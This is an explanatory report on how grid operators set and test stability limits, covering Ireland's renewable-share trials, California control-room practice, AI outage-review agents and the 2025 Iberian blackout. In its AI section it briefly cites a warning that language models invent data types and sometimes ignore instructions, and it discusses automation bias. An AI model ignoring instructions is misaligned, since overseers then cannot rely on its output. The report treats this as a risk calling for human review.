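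The 55 percent trial began after the operators got new control-room tools for handling high frequency and ramps in output. EirGrid and SONI's *DS3 Programme Operational Capability Outlook 2016* (2016) sets out the remaining steps they planned. They would move to 60 percent once they could pay for new services from batteries and flexible customers, and to 65 percent once almost all power plants could withstand a frequency change of 1 Hz per second. New voltage and frequency policies would allow 70 percent, and better control-room tools would allow 75 percent.

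The steps didn't follow that plan. SONI's *DS3 Programme Transition Plan Q4 2018* (2018) records that the grid had reached 65 percent without the frequency change, which was now part of the work for 70 percent. That work also included faster reserves and a stability tool that could look ahead. For 75 percent, the plan listed a permanent scheme to disconnect wind farms when grid frequency is high, a lower inertia floor of 17,500 megawatt-seconds, and a minimum of seven large conventional units.

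EirGrid's *Draft Annual Electricity Transmission Performance Report 2021* describes the 70 percent trial as successful. 4NI's *Third of NI power comes from renewable sources* gives the figure of 232 hours for the 75 percent trial that followed. According to the energy company GridBeyond, the minimum was still eight large units when EirGrid announced the permanent change on 7 April 2022. The inertia floor was still 23,000 megawatt-seconds in 2023. The operators therefore raised the percentage without first loosening the other two limits, which still protected the grid if 75 percent proved too high.

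Under EirGrid and SONI's current procedure for such a change, specialists study the grid under many conditions. A joint committee of experienced staff then decides whether to allow a trial and on what terms, including how many hours the grid must operate under the new limit. Operations staff can suspend the trial at any time if "adverse impacts arise". Afterwards the committee can end the trial, extend it if there is too little evidence, or make the new limit permanent. The roadmap gives no numerical trigger for a suspension, so staff must judge when one is needed. Returning to the old limit would be quick, since they would only have to turn down wind farms and run more conventional plant.

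### The companion limits

SNSP is one of several limits that apply at the same time. EirGrid and SONI's *Weekly Operational Constraints Update* (2026) lists these others for the week of 31 August:

- After a listed loss, the frequency may change by at most 1 Hz per second.
- The rotating machines must store at least 28,000 megawatt-seconds, an interim figure.
- At least seven large conventional units must be running, with at least four in the Republic and two in Northern Ireland.
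- No listed fault may remove more than 900 megawatts of demand and exports together.

The requirement to keep a minimum number of units running can hold SNSP below 75 percent. If each of the seven units had to produce at least 150 megawatts (an invented figure), together they would supply 1,050 megawatts. With demand at 3,095 megawatts and no exports, wind and solar could then supply at most 66 percent of demand.

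The limit on how fast the frequency could change used to be 0.5 Hz per second. Hurtado, Jafarian and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Assessment of Low-Inertia Power Systems*, report that the 2010 studies found that losing the largest single source on a windy day could push the rate above 0.5 but not above 1. If plants then disconnected because the frequency was changing too fast, one loss would lead to others. Before the limit could rise to 1 Hz per second, owners had to change the settings on their equipment, and all the large conventional generators had to pass tests. The operators began a trial of the new limit in June 2020 and made it permanent when the trial ended in May 2023, more than a decade after the 2010 studies.

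The minimum number of units fell more quickly. According to ESIG's *Collaboration is key to accelerating the energy transition in Ireland and Northern Ireland*, the operators first studied whether seven units could provide enough ramping, system strength, and voltage and dynamic stability. They began the trial in May 2023. EirGrid reported that conditions allowed running with seven units about 11 percent of the time over ten months, or roughly 800 hours. The reduction became permanent in 2024. In May 2026, after further studies and a trial, SONI (2026) announced that Northern Ireland could run with two large units instead of three under defined conditions, while the all-island minimum remained at seven.

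Ireland and Northern Ireland each have their own minimum because the main connection between them, the North–South tie line, can fail. Each would then have to keep its frequency stable with its own machines.

### Simulation beside the fixed limits

Like PJM and ERCOT, the operators simulate the present grid. Their Look-ahead Security Assessment Tool (LSAT) has run in the control rooms since 2010 and tests about 800 contingencies every five minutes for synchronism, frequency and voltage. Since December 2020 it has also assessed forecast conditions, for example ten hours ahead, which gives operators time to change the schedule.

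LSAT applies stricter limits than the operating rules to allow for errors in models and data, much like the operating margin in Australia. It flags a frequency change above 0.9 Hz per second, while the rules allow 1 Hz per second, and a frequency above 50.8 Hz, while the rules allow 51 Hz.

Hurtado and colleagues, most of whom work at EirGrid, analysed LSAT's results for June 2023. Of 8,594 runs, 418 contained at least one problem:

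| Limit reached in the simulation | Runs |
|---|---|
| Voltage | 160 |
| Rate of change of frequency | 116 |
| Loss of synchronism | 67 |
| Frequency too high | 49 |
| Frequency too low | 26 |

They conclude that frequency was the main constraint, since the three frequency categories total 191 runs. But many of the frequency problems arose when there was little wind and plenty of inertia. Demand was high at these times, the generators were running hard and the cables were importing, so a single failure could remove a lot of power. Losing the tie line could also leave one side short of power. SNSP was probably well below its limit in many of these hours, so an operator watching only that percentage would have missed the danger. All the synchronism problems were local and unrelated to low inertia.

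Operators can also use the simulations to change other limits from hour to hour. They normally hold primary reserve equal to 75 percent of the largest single source of power, but they raise it to as much as 80 percent when LSAT shows a need. Studies done a week ahead set the scheduling limits on the tie line, while real-time analysis sets the limit used in dispatch.

In 2024, LSAT could not predict certain slow oscillations or resonances between generators and power electronics. The operators had seen a few cases but could identify them only afterwards. The fixed limits provide some protection against problems the simulation leaves out.

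### What 232 quiet hours can show

The 75 percent trial provided good evidence about ordinary operation. Over 232 hours, staff had to forecast the wind, control voltages and keep enough reserve with fewer synchronous machines, so routine difficulties had many chances to appear.

The trial was much weaker evidence about rare faults. The grid spent only 232 hours above 70 percent, about 3 percent of the 11 months. If a dangerous fault happens once a year on average, the chance of one occurring in those hours is 2.6 percent. At that rate, the operators would have needed about a century for a 95 percent chance of seeing one such fault above 70 percent. These figures assume that faults are as likely on calm days as on windy ones. Storms cause many faults, so the real chance was probably higher, but a trial of any practical length would still miss most rare events.

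Simulation covers far more contingencies. At 800 every five minutes, LSAT would have tested about 2.2 million cases during those 232 hours. But any error in the plant models would affect every run, as at PJM and in Australia. Tests on the generators helped because they showed directly whether the generators could withstand a faster frequency change.

Recordings of smaller disturbances provide another check. SONI describes a monitoring system, in service since December 2017, that records how plants perform in real disturbances, and the operators use such results to correct their models. They also measured the frequency after major losses and found no breach of the 1 Hz limit. A mild disturbance can show that a model is wrong. A good match is encouraging, but equipment may still behave differently in a severe disturbance.

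### The problem that stopped the next step

Data centres in Ireland respond to voltage dips much as those in Virginia do, by switching to backup power. EirGrid's *Fault Ride Through / Active Power Recovery / Rate of Change of Frequency* (2026) lists five faults after which they did so:

| Date | Demand lost | Share of data-centre demand |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January 2022 | 74 MW | 16% |
| 13 December 2022 | 204 MW | 34% |
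| 26 January 2025 | 321 MW | 44% |
| 8 May 2025 | 387 MW | 52% |
| 6 June 2026 | 480 MW | 52% |

The first of these happened during the 75 percent trial. The loss of 74 megawatts was too small to threaten the grid, and the trial succeeded. But data centres were using only about 460 megawatts that day, and by June 2026 their demand had peaked at about 1,000 megawatts. The trial did not test how the grid would work at 75 percent with twice as much data-centre demand.

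All five faults involved a single phase. To estimate the effect of a three-phase fault, EirGrid simulates each data centre's protection using data from its owner. The simulations show that 90 percent of the demand could disconnect. The recorded events make a large loss credible, but none directly tests the 90 percent figure. EirGrid has to act on it anyway, because waiting for a three-phase fault to check it could mean a blackout.

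At the June peak, a loss of 90 percent would have been 900 megawatts, the maximum permitted. With 23,000 megawatt-seconds of inertia, the formula gives a frequency change of 0.98 Hz per second, just within the rule but above LSAT's stricter limit. EirGrid has used two large synchronous condensers to raise the inertia floor to 28,000 megawatt-seconds, which lowers the rate to 0.80 Hz per second. At that level, losing 900 megawatts of demand could raise Ireland's frequency by 0.8 Hz in one second if nothing responded, whereas PJM's frequency rose by less than 0.1 Hz when it lost about 4,000 megawatts of demand in Virginia.

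EirGrid has also limited battery charging, so that batteries can absorb surplus power after a fault, and made wind farms respond sooner to high frequency. It decided to do more analysis before beginning the 80 percent trial. The operators tightened the companion limits but kept the SNSP limit at 75 percent, so they did not reverse an earlier increase.

### Curtailed wind and the risk of a blackout

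Some renewable energy goes unused because of these precautions. EirGrid had to turn down 13.2 percent of the available wind energy in the Republic in the first half of 2026 (EirGrid, 2026). That figure overstates the energy lost to the SNSP limit, because it also includes energy lost to local network congestion and in hours when the island had more renewable power than it could use or export. In a study for 2027 that assumes many more wind and solar farms, EirGrid and SONI's *Shaping Our Electricity Future Advisory Council Meeting #14* (2026) puts this surplus alone at 2,060 gigawatt-hours a year, none of which a higher SNSP limit could recover.

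The last increase probably added little wind and solar energy at first. If demand and exports averaged 4,400 megawatts during the trial's 232 hours, the extra five percentage points allowed at most 220 megawatts more wind and solar, or about 51 gigawatt-hours. That is roughly 0.1 percent of the island's yearly electricity consumption, though the gain grows as companies build more wind farms.

A better criticism is that the limit restricts wind across the whole island to deal with problems that may exist in only one area. EirGrid and SONI accept this, and in their roadmap they describe the SNSP limit as a temporary measure. In 2025 they planned to remove it as an active constraint in 2027 if enough local limits were in place. They aimed to be able to run the system at 95 percent SNSP by 2030.

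Those dates were tied to government targets for renewable energy, which could encourage operators to act before they had enough evidence. However, the operators postponed the 80 percent SNSP trial when the data-centre risk grew. The rules for data centres have changed more slowly than their demand for electricity. EirGrid began discussing the problem with the industry in 2022 but submitted its proposed requirements to the regulator only in April 2026. The Irish Times' *Fear of electricity blackouts in Ireland prompts new protocols for data centres* (2026) reported EirGrid's warning that its existing measures "may soon become exhausted". The proposal would give data centres two years to comply.

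More inertia can't make up for a long delay. EirGrid simulated the loss of 1,800 megawatts of data-centre demand, a level that existing contracts allow, together with a 500-megawatt export. Keeping the rate of frequency change below 0.9 Hz per second would take about 60,000 megawatt-seconds of inertia, more than twice the present floor. Data-centre demand is also reducing the room for exports. It averaged about 900 megawatts in May, of which a severe fault could remove 810. That left 90 megawatts for the export on any one cable. Lower exports also reduce the amount of wind power that the SNSP formula allows.

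## California: how control-room staff work when headroom shrinks

Written procedures describe what grid operators should do as a flow nears its limit. In 2001, during California's electricity crisis, Emery Roe, Paul Schulman and several colleagues began studying what operators do in practice in the control room of the California Independent System Operator (California ISO). They found that the staff paid attention to how many ways they had left to correct a problem, as well as how close the grid was to its limits. The main account of this research, Schulman and Roe's *High Reliability Management* (2008), covers the years up to 2006.

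### Inside the control room

California had recently restructured its electricity industry, so the California ISO had to balance the grid with plants that belonged to other companies, some of them with competing interests. In *Systems that Should Have Failed*, De Bruijne and van Eeten count 125 days during the crisis on which reserves were down to 1.5 percent and the operator declared its most serious level of emergency. Rolling blackouts occurred on only eight days, for 27 hours in total. Customers lost no more energy than the state's homes use in an hour, which was normal for the utilities before restructuring.

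De Bruijne and van Eeten both worked with Roe and Schulman. The researchers watched operators at work and conducted more than 130 staff interviews across their studies of electricity, water and telephone networks. California accounts for only some of these interviews. In *Networked reliability* (2006), de Bruijne reconstructed the crisis from inside the same control room and found that reliability depended increasingly on what staff did in real time.

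In *A control room metric for evaluating success and failure in high reliability crisis management*, first published in 2011, Schulman and Roe explain why grid operators can't rely on fixed procedures as heavily as nuclear plant staff do. Guards control a nuclear plant's site, and the plant doesn't have to follow changes in demand, so conditions stay steady enough for staff to use the same routines every day. Grid operators can't control the weather or how much electricity customers use, so they have to keep changing their methods to keep the result steady.

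### Four ways of working

Schulman and Roe describe four modes of working, depending on how volatile conditions are and how many options the staff have. An option is anything that would help keep the grid within its limits, such as a plant that can change its output, a reserve unit that can start, or another route for the power.

| Mode | Conditions | Options | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just-in-case | Stable | Many | Work out in advance what they would do if something failed |
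| Just-in-time | Volatile | Many | Improvise, combining whatever is available |
| Just-for-now | Volatile | Few | Apply quick fixes that may not last |
| Just-this-way | Stabilised by emergency orders | Few | Make everyone follow a single plan |

On a mild morning, operators have time to plan for the loss of a large plant. If the plant trips that afternoon, while demand is rising, they may have to improvise. Improvising works as long as they have alternatives, such as another plant to call if the first can't raise its output.

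Just-for-now is the high-risk mode, and the one operators most want to leave. They may have only one plant left that can relieve an overloaded line. If they use it, they have nothing left for the next problem, which in volatile conditions may be minutes away. A quick fix can also create a new problem elsewhere that they have no means of correcting.

Operators can get out of this situation by finding more options, for example by persuading a plant owner to delay maintenance. Otherwise they can declare an emergency and move to "just-this-way" mode, in which they impose one plan on everyone connected to the grid. That plan may include cutting off customers. This move can take operators out of the most dangerous part of the crisis, although to the public it looks like the start.

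### Headroom and options

Headroom doesn't measure how far operators can lower the flow. Suppose an interface has an operating limit of 4,000 megawatts and is carrying 3,900 on both Monday and Tuesday, which leaves 100 megawatts of headroom each day. On Monday, operators can lower the flow by 600 megawatts within ten minutes by changing the output of several plants. On Tuesday, most of those plants are out for repair, and operators can lower it by only 60 megawatts in the same time.

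Then a line trips and the limit falls to 3,700 megawatts, which puts the flow 200 over the limit. On Monday the operators correct this in three or four minutes. On Tuesday they are still 140 megawatts over after ten minutes, and they have used their last option.

According to Schulman and Roe, operators treat a loss of options as a crisis, even while every customer still has power. They also treat it as a crisis when they stop understanding what the grid is doing, because they can no longer match it to a familiar pattern or plan the next step. They judge their control room by the next possible failure, and a long run of successes doesn't reassure them much.

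An option is useful only if someone has the authority to use it, as the 1996 case of the dam at The Dalles showed. In California, operators often had to negotiate. De Bruijne and van Eeten report "informal wheeling and dealing" between control rooms and other companies, which gave staff options that weren't in any formal procedure.

Schulman and Roe describe normal operation as keeping the grid within a band whose edges come from both formal limits and working practice. Flows and frequency vary inside the band, and operators correct them when either approaches an edge. On a day with few options, it makes sense for staff to act earlier than the formal limit requires.

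Working practices can also loosen. De Bruijne and van Eeten include "the gradual redefinition of reliability norms" among the changes that helped organisations cope. Their figures on overloaded lines and rule violations showed that the California ISO was operating closer to failure during the crisis. They treat this as successful adaptation because the power mostly stayed on. After a blackout, investigators might have described the same behaviour as a decline in standards. A band that staff set by experience needs an outside check, such as a regular simulation of what the grid would survive.

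### Working around the dispatch software

In *Transitioning to Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Schulman (2015) described two occasions when new software made the operators' work harder. In one, in October 2004, the California ISO introduced a program that searched for the cheapest dispatch every five minutes. The ISO wanted dispatchers to intervene less often. Some of the program's early errors were obvious, including a dispatch of 5 million megawatts, nearly 60 times the record demand on the Texas grid. Later errors were harder to spot. Operators could no longer follow the logic of some dispatches, and plant operators complained that their instructions had become more erratic.

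The operators found a way to correct the program by altering the demand forecast it used. If they expected it to schedule 200 megawatts too little, for instance, they could raise the forecast by 200. The software engineers then used these corrections to tune the program.

This is good evidence that the operators distrusted the software and that its engineers learned from their distrust. It is weaker evidence that the corrections were right, because Schulman does not compare them with what the program would have done by itself. An altered forecast can also mislead anyone else who takes it for a real one.

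In the second case, the California ISO introduced a much larger system all at once, automating a day-ahead market with about 3,000 pricing points. One operator complained that it "squeezes every megawatt out of the system", leaving staff with nothing to draw on except their reserves. The program minimises spare capacity as a cost, while operators want to keep it available in case they need it. Another operator said that a difference of one megawatt, too small for a person to notice, could now matter a great deal.

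Project managers had expected control-room staff to cope with the difficulties. An operator agreed that they had, but said that they had to do so for too long and that it took far too much attention. Schulman objected to introducing everything together because staff couldn't go back to the old method for just the part that was failing.

In Schulman's view, automation helps when there are few variables to control, the response has to be fast, and conditions don't vary much. A relay that clears a short circuit in a tenth of a second fits that description. Automation is riskier when there are many variables and predicting the system takes experience, as in redispatching a stressed grid.

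### How much one control room can show

The California research followed one control room through a crisis and its aftermath, and the researchers admired the people they were watching. De Bruijne and van Eeten call the staff's performance "an astonishing feat". Such admiration is limited evidence of reliability, since Bonneville's dispatchers might well have impressed an observer on the day before the August 1996 blackout. The same team's second case, the Dutch mobile network KPN Mobile, was also a success. Its number of customers grew sevenfold while incidents affecting customers rose by 50 percent. A stronger test would compare these control rooms with one that had similar staff and failed.

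Luck may also explain part of the result. A day with 1.5 percent reserves and no blackout is little evidence that the grid would have survived losing its largest plant. The same caution applies to the quiet hours of Ireland's 75 percent trial.

The more serious limitation for stability is that skill at improvising depends on feedback. Dispatchers who try a new way to balance supply and demand see within minutes whether it worked, but when they create a new pattern of flows, their screens don't show whether the grid would still survive a fault. Years of experience can therefore make them very good at balancing without improving their judgement of stability. De Bruijne and van Eeten found that operators increasingly worked "outside analysis", in situations that engineers had not studied. That may be acceptable for balancing, but where transient stability is concerned, it is the situation that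 NERC's old rule on unknown operating states treated as an emergency.

Schulman and Roe restrict their account to infrastructures with control rooms and legal duties of reliability, and they don't argue that a good control room guarantees a good outcome. They recommend judging leaders in a crisis partly by whether they help or hinder the control room. Their example is the recovery of electricity service after the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. A director at the local utility explained the recovery by saying that "we supervisors just stayed the hell out of the way".

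Independent tests are scarce. Boin and van Eeten noted in *The Resilient Organization* that empirical research on resilient organisations is "quite rare", and van Eeten was part of the California team. *A National Academy of Reliable Infrastructure Management*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes Roe's later proposal for a national academy that would assess how infrastructure control rooms perform. Among other things, the academy would examine whether rules written after a disaster weaken a control room's proven ability to stop disruptions from spreading. Such assessments could supply the comparisons that the California study lacks, especially if they included control rooms that had failed.

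### Screens, phone calls and rules of thumb

Anderson, Kincic and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*, a review from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), that American operators seldom have an engineer's training. Most have worked on power lines, in substations, or with the reactors and power systems of naval ships. They tend to recognise a situation from earlier ones, think of one plausible action, and imagine its effects. If it seems likely to work, they take it, and otherwise they think of another. They don't usually list and compare all the alternatives.

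Operators test the data in a similar way. If a line shows no flow, they ask whether its breaker is really open. If the power entering a substation doesn't match the power leaving it, they suspect a faulty reading. These checks are quick and catch many measurement errors, but they are little help in judging whether a simulated swing is right.

Anderson and colleagues found that experienced operators know which way an action will push the grid. They know, for example, that switching in a capacitor raises the local voltage. In unusual conditions, however, they find it very hard to estimate the size of the effect, so they need simulation software most when the grid is in a state they haven't seen before. Engineers have also had the fewest chances to check the software against reality in those conditions.

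The review describes operators as sceptical of new technology and unwilling to use a tool that isn't extremely consistent and accurate. This comparison with engineers comes from earlier literature, so it is a general tendency, not a measurement. The scepticism is reasonable because operators have to act on the results. Frequent false alarms distract them from the grid, and if a tool fails during a storm, they have no time to replace it.

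Operators also phone neighbouring control rooms to check what their screens show. An earlier PNNL study, based on transcripts and interviews from a blackout, found that operators called neighbours for information that their own displays could have shown them. Better displays might make some of these calls unnecessary, but a neighbouring operator can confirm a doubtful reading and say what they are about to do, which measurements of the grid's current state can't show.

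All of this depends on experienced staff who aren't overloaded. In a survey of 20 grid operators, the most frequently reported weaknesses were inexperience, high mental workload and fatigue. The sample is small, and people don't always recognise their own errors, but the answers fit Schulman's account of software that took up too much attention.

*Online Analysis of Wind and Solar Part II* (Makarov, Ma and colleagues, 2012) describes two tools intended for the California ISO. The first, which was already running in the control centre, estimated how much capacity operators would need to follow changes in wind, solar and demand. The second, still in development, was meant to show the probability that forecast errors would cause a flow to exceed its limit.

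An operator would learn more from that probability than from headroom alone. With 100 megawatts of headroom, a 2 percent chance of exceeding the limit calls for a different response from a 30 percent chance. But the calculation covers only errors in the forecast flow, so if the stability limit is too high, the real risk is greater than the displayed probability.

### AI assistants

The California ISO now uses AI agents in production to review outages, but not to control the grid. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) describes how the agents work. Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, which built the system with the California ISO, so this is a supplier's account.

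Owners of power plants and transmission lines must ask permission before taking equipment out of service. The California ISO, which also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, receives more than 700 new requests a day, and reviewing them takes staff about 40 hours in total. Software agents now analyse over 500 of the next day's requests each night in less than eight minutes. They compare each request with past outages, check its modelling and flag anything unusual. They can also answer questions about operating procedures, with citations. If staff ask which outages affect "COI", the agents search for outages on the California–Oregon Intertie, whereas a general chatbot might read "COI" as "certificate of insurance".

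Outage review is a sensible place to start using the agents. Staff see the results before the working day begins, so they have time to question them, and they still make the final decision. Because the agents handle only one part of the work, going back to the old method is easier than it was with the successor to the 2004 market software.

The published results are mostly about time saved. They don't include how many dangerous combinations of outages the agents missed, or how often reviewers disagreed with them. At the conference panel Khuhro describes, someone asked how to test for missed events, and the panel recommended comparing the AI with conventional methods and keeping people involved as a second line of defence.

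But the second line can weaken as people come to trust the first. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. Suppose 5 of 500 requests are dangerous and the agents flag 4 of them. A reviewer who reads every request might find the fifth, but one who has started to concentrate on the flagged requests probably won't. Operators' scepticism of new tools offers some protection, but they gradually have less reason to be sceptical when a tool is right for months.

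At the same panel, PNNL's Alex Anderson warned that language models make up types of data and sometimes ignore instructions. His team's design has AI agents follow the steps an operator would take and then run an ordinary contingency analysis on whatever they recommend. That should catch a recommendation that overloads a line in the grid model, but it can't catch an error in the grid model.

Other assistants are at an earlier stage. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from an American national laboratory, presents eGridGPT, which combines a language model with simulations of the grid. The laboratory wants it to help with tasks such as studying 1,000 outage scenarios in 30 minutes and sorting through 1,000 alarms an hour. Even if the software can do these tasks, it may not help operators make better decisions.

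Researchers have had users test another kind of aid, a prototype neural network that recommends how to respond to a contingency. The researchers measured how well people performed with it, estimated their mental workload from changes in heart rate, and interviewed them afterwards. This kind of experiment can reveal that a tool gives good advice but takes too much effort to use, which a software test would miss.

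Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that, for high-risk uses, the people and the AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation. By that standard, testing only an assistant's accuracy is not enough. A trial could give experienced operators in a training simulator an assistant that is usually right but occasionally recommends something dangerous. The researchers could then record how often the operators noticed and how many options they still had when they did.

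## Spain and Portugal 2025: a failure outside the tracked limits

On 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. Voltages across the Iberian 400-kilovolt grid were within their permitted range when the sequence of events began. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate. The panel calls this the first overvoltage blackout on the European grid in *Expert Panel Final Report*, the slides that accompanied its findings on 20 March 2026.

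Staff at Red Eléctrica, which operates the Spanish grid, had spent much of the previous half hour suppressing oscillations. They succeeded, but their measures also raised the voltage.

### How overvoltage spreads

Too much reactive power raises the voltage. A long line produces some whenever it is energised, but also consumes more as its current grows. Its net production is roughly

Q = BV² − XP²/V²

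where V is the voltage, P the power flow, X the line's reactance, and B its susceptance, a measure of how strongly the line acts as a capacitor.

A 400-kilovolt line about 200 kilometres long might, for example, have a reactance of 60 ohms and a susceptance of 0.0008 siemens. When it carries 1,000 megawatts, it consumes 247 megavars more than it produces. At 500 megawatts, it produces 34 megavars more than it consumes. If the voltage then rises to 420 kilovolts, the surplus grows to 56 megavars.

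Power plants can absorb this surplus reactive power, but most Spanish wind and solar plants did so only in proportion to their output. When such a plant trips, it stops absorbing reactive power. The lines also carry less power without its output, so they consume less reactive power. Both effects raise the voltage, which can trip the next plant's overvoltage protection. In more familiar cascades, such as those of 1996, each lost line overloads others, but in Spain many lines were carrying less and less power.

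The first large trip disconnected plants near Granada that were supplying 355 megawatts and absorbing 165 megavars. According to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the voltage at their connection to the 400-kilovolt grid rose from just under 418 to 424 kilovolts.

### Oscillations and their remedies

At 12:03, power and voltage began to oscillate at 0.63 Hz, mainly in Spain and Portugal. The oscillation lasted almost five minutes and moved voltages by up to 30 kilovolts. A weaker one followed at 12:16. From 12:19 to 12:22, the Iberian grid was part of a slower, 0.21 Hz oscillation in which large areas of Europe swung against each other.

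In August 1996, similar oscillations in the American West grew until the grid broke apart. Red Eléctrica and the French operator RTE had agreed on a protocol for stopping them:

| Measure | Purpose | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnect 400-kilovolt lines | Tie the generators together more strongly | The extra lines produce reactive power |
| Cut scheduled exports to France from 2,300 to 1,000 MW, and to Portugal from 2,545 to 2,000 MW | Reduce the load on the lines between the areas | Lines carry less power and consume less reactive power |
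| Hold the direct-current link to France at 1,000 MW | Stop the link from following the swings | The link keeps exporting when Spain runs short of power |

Spain had to reduce generation to lower exports. The cheapest offers came mostly from solar plants in the south, far from the French border, so power flows fell on many lines. These plants also absorbed less reactive power as their output fell.

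The oscillations had pulled some voltages down to 375 kilovolts, so operators disconnected shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. When the voltage recovered, they needed the reactors again. They started reconnecting them at 12:22, but at 12:32 only about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was in service. Operators had to choose and switch the rest by hand. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) reports more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage control that morning.

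Red Eléctrica argues that damping becomes the top priority when such oscillations appear. Prioritizing damping was reasonable at 12:03, when the voltage was low and a growing oscillation could have split the grid. The weakness was treating oscillations and voltage as separate problems. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) identifies the direct cause as "overlooked interactions between power system oscillations and voltage stability".

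EPRI, an American research institute, also questions whether the protocol suited the first oscillation. Reducing flows and reconnecting lines can damp a natural oscillation, but when equipment is forcing the grid to oscillate, operators usually have to find and remove the source. Red Eléctrica later traced the 0.63 Hz oscillation to a likely control fault at a solar plant in Badajoz. The expert panel attributes it more generally to converters in one area of southern Spain. The operators did not know at the time that the source was local, so they changed flows across the country.

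### The last 84 seconds

At 12:32:00 the oscillations had died away and the voltage was below 420 kilovolts, but it then began to rise. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. At a power factor of 0.98, the most absorbing setting EPRI gives for these plants, they would have absorbed about 100 megavars less reactive power as a result. Smaller wind and solar units lost another 208 megawatts. Net demand on local distribution networks rose by 317 megawatts, partly because rooftop solar units disconnected.

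Modern Power Systems and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* give the rest of the sequence from the panel's factual and final reports:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations in Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing at least 928 MW |
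| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20 | The connection to Morocco opens |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

No short circuit started the blackout, and the generators stayed in step for more than 20 seconds after the Granada trip, so this was not a classic failure of transient stability. By the time the generators began to lose synchronism, Spain had lost over 2.5 gigawatts of generation. Power flowed in from France to replace it, reaching 4,609 megawatts on the alternating-current lines, according to Red Eléctrica. The Iberian generators then fell out of step with the rest of Europe.

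The panel's simulations suggest that more reactive power margin could have prevented the cascade. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that the grid would have lost synchronism "even with significantly higher inertia values". A control-room tool that tested only short circuits and their effect on synchronism would therefore probably have missed the danger.

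The automatic defences were also designed for a different problem, a shortage of generation. As the frequency fell, they disconnected about 2,000 megawatts of pumps at 49.5 Hz, then more pumps and other customers, but removing demand also raises the voltage. The schemes worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Meanwhile, the direct-current link kept sending 1,000 megawatts to France because operators had fixed its output to help with the oscillations.

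According to Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of load and Portugal lost 5,900, which was all the demand on both mainland grids. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next morning, and Spain's transmission grid at about 04:00.

### Why the voltage looked normal

Spain's upper voltage limit for its 400-kilovolt grid was 435 kilovolts, and at 12:32 an operator would have seen voltages at least 15 kilovolts below it. But the danger came from how strongly voltage reacted to small changes in output and flow, which the limit did not cover. EPRI notes that public Spanish standards had no detailed requirements for reactive power reserves or for how fast voltage could change.

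The voltage limit also applied to the main-grid side of a transformer, while some plants' protection measured voltage on the other side. Many renewable plants share a 220-kilovolt collector substation, which connects to the main grid through a transformer. A tap changer adjusts the transformer's ratio in steps to keep the voltage on the plants' side steady. Red Eléctrica infers that the taps near Granada were still set for the earlier low voltages and could not keep up with the rise. Overvoltage protection on the 220-kilovolt side therefore tripped while the main grid was at 417.9 kilovolts.

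Between 11:04 and 11:09 that morning, voltages at some substations had risen by about 30 kilovolts, and two railway transformers near Zaragoza had tripped. Red Eléctrica describes this as a prelude to the larger failure later that day, but still considers the system to have been normal until noon. EPRI disagrees that it was normal. It treats large, rapid voltage changes as an early sign of instability, and points to years of overvoltage problems that had become most noticeable in the preceding weeks.

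The high voltage in Spain did not count as a violation even on the official scale for grid incidents. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the final report, explains that the voltage exceeded 1.1 times its reference value for 16 seconds, but the scale counts only periods longer than 30 seconds. The oscillations did not violate any of the scale's criteria either.

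### Decisions before the collapse

Red Eléctrica chooses each day how many conventional plants must run to control voltage. On the evening of 27 April, a unit in Andalusia scheduled to run the next day became unavailable. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight. After new security assessments in the morning, it decided it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. EPRI found that fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled for 28 April than for any other day of 2025.

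Red Eléctrica (2025) said in a press release that it had made its calculations "always assuming that all groups comply" with their obligations. This assumption leaves no buffer for running plants that underperform, though it may be a fair basis for dividing legal responsibility. Australia's operator, by comparison, measures how far plants and flows deviate from their targets and subtracts an allowance for those deviations.

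EPRI reported that investigations up to then had not documented which real-time tools Red Eléctrica's control room used or how they performed. Software that runs every five or ten minutes can fall behind when operators are switching equipment rapidly. After more than 100 actions in a morning, the latest completed study might not match the current state of the grid.

The operators recognised that they were running short of voltage control. After the second oscillation they asked for another gas plant in Andalusia, but it needed 90 minutes to start and would have reached its minimum output at 14:00. Schulman and Roe's research in California suggests counting the options that operators can use in time, and the gas plant would not have counted as one at 12:32. EPRI asks why the reports discuss only gas plants, since operators elsewhere often use hydro plants to damp oscillations.

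### Buffers that did not exist

Spain's conventional plants were supposed to absorb reactive power when the voltage rose. The panel found that several large ones reached the required value less than 75 percent of the time. Spanish rules accepted 75 percent, measured in five-minute samples over each hour, and set no financial penalty for falling short. A plant could therefore comply while missing the required value for 15 minutes of an hour, much longer than the collapse itself, which took less than two minutes.

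Spain also required large synchronous generators to be able to absorb reactive power equal to only 15 percent of their rated output, while most grids require at least 33 percent, according to EPRI. A 400-megawatt plant would have to be able to absorb 60 megavars in Spain and at least 132 on most other grids. Replacing the absorption lost in the Granada trip would have taken almost three such plants, each absorbing the full 60 megavars.

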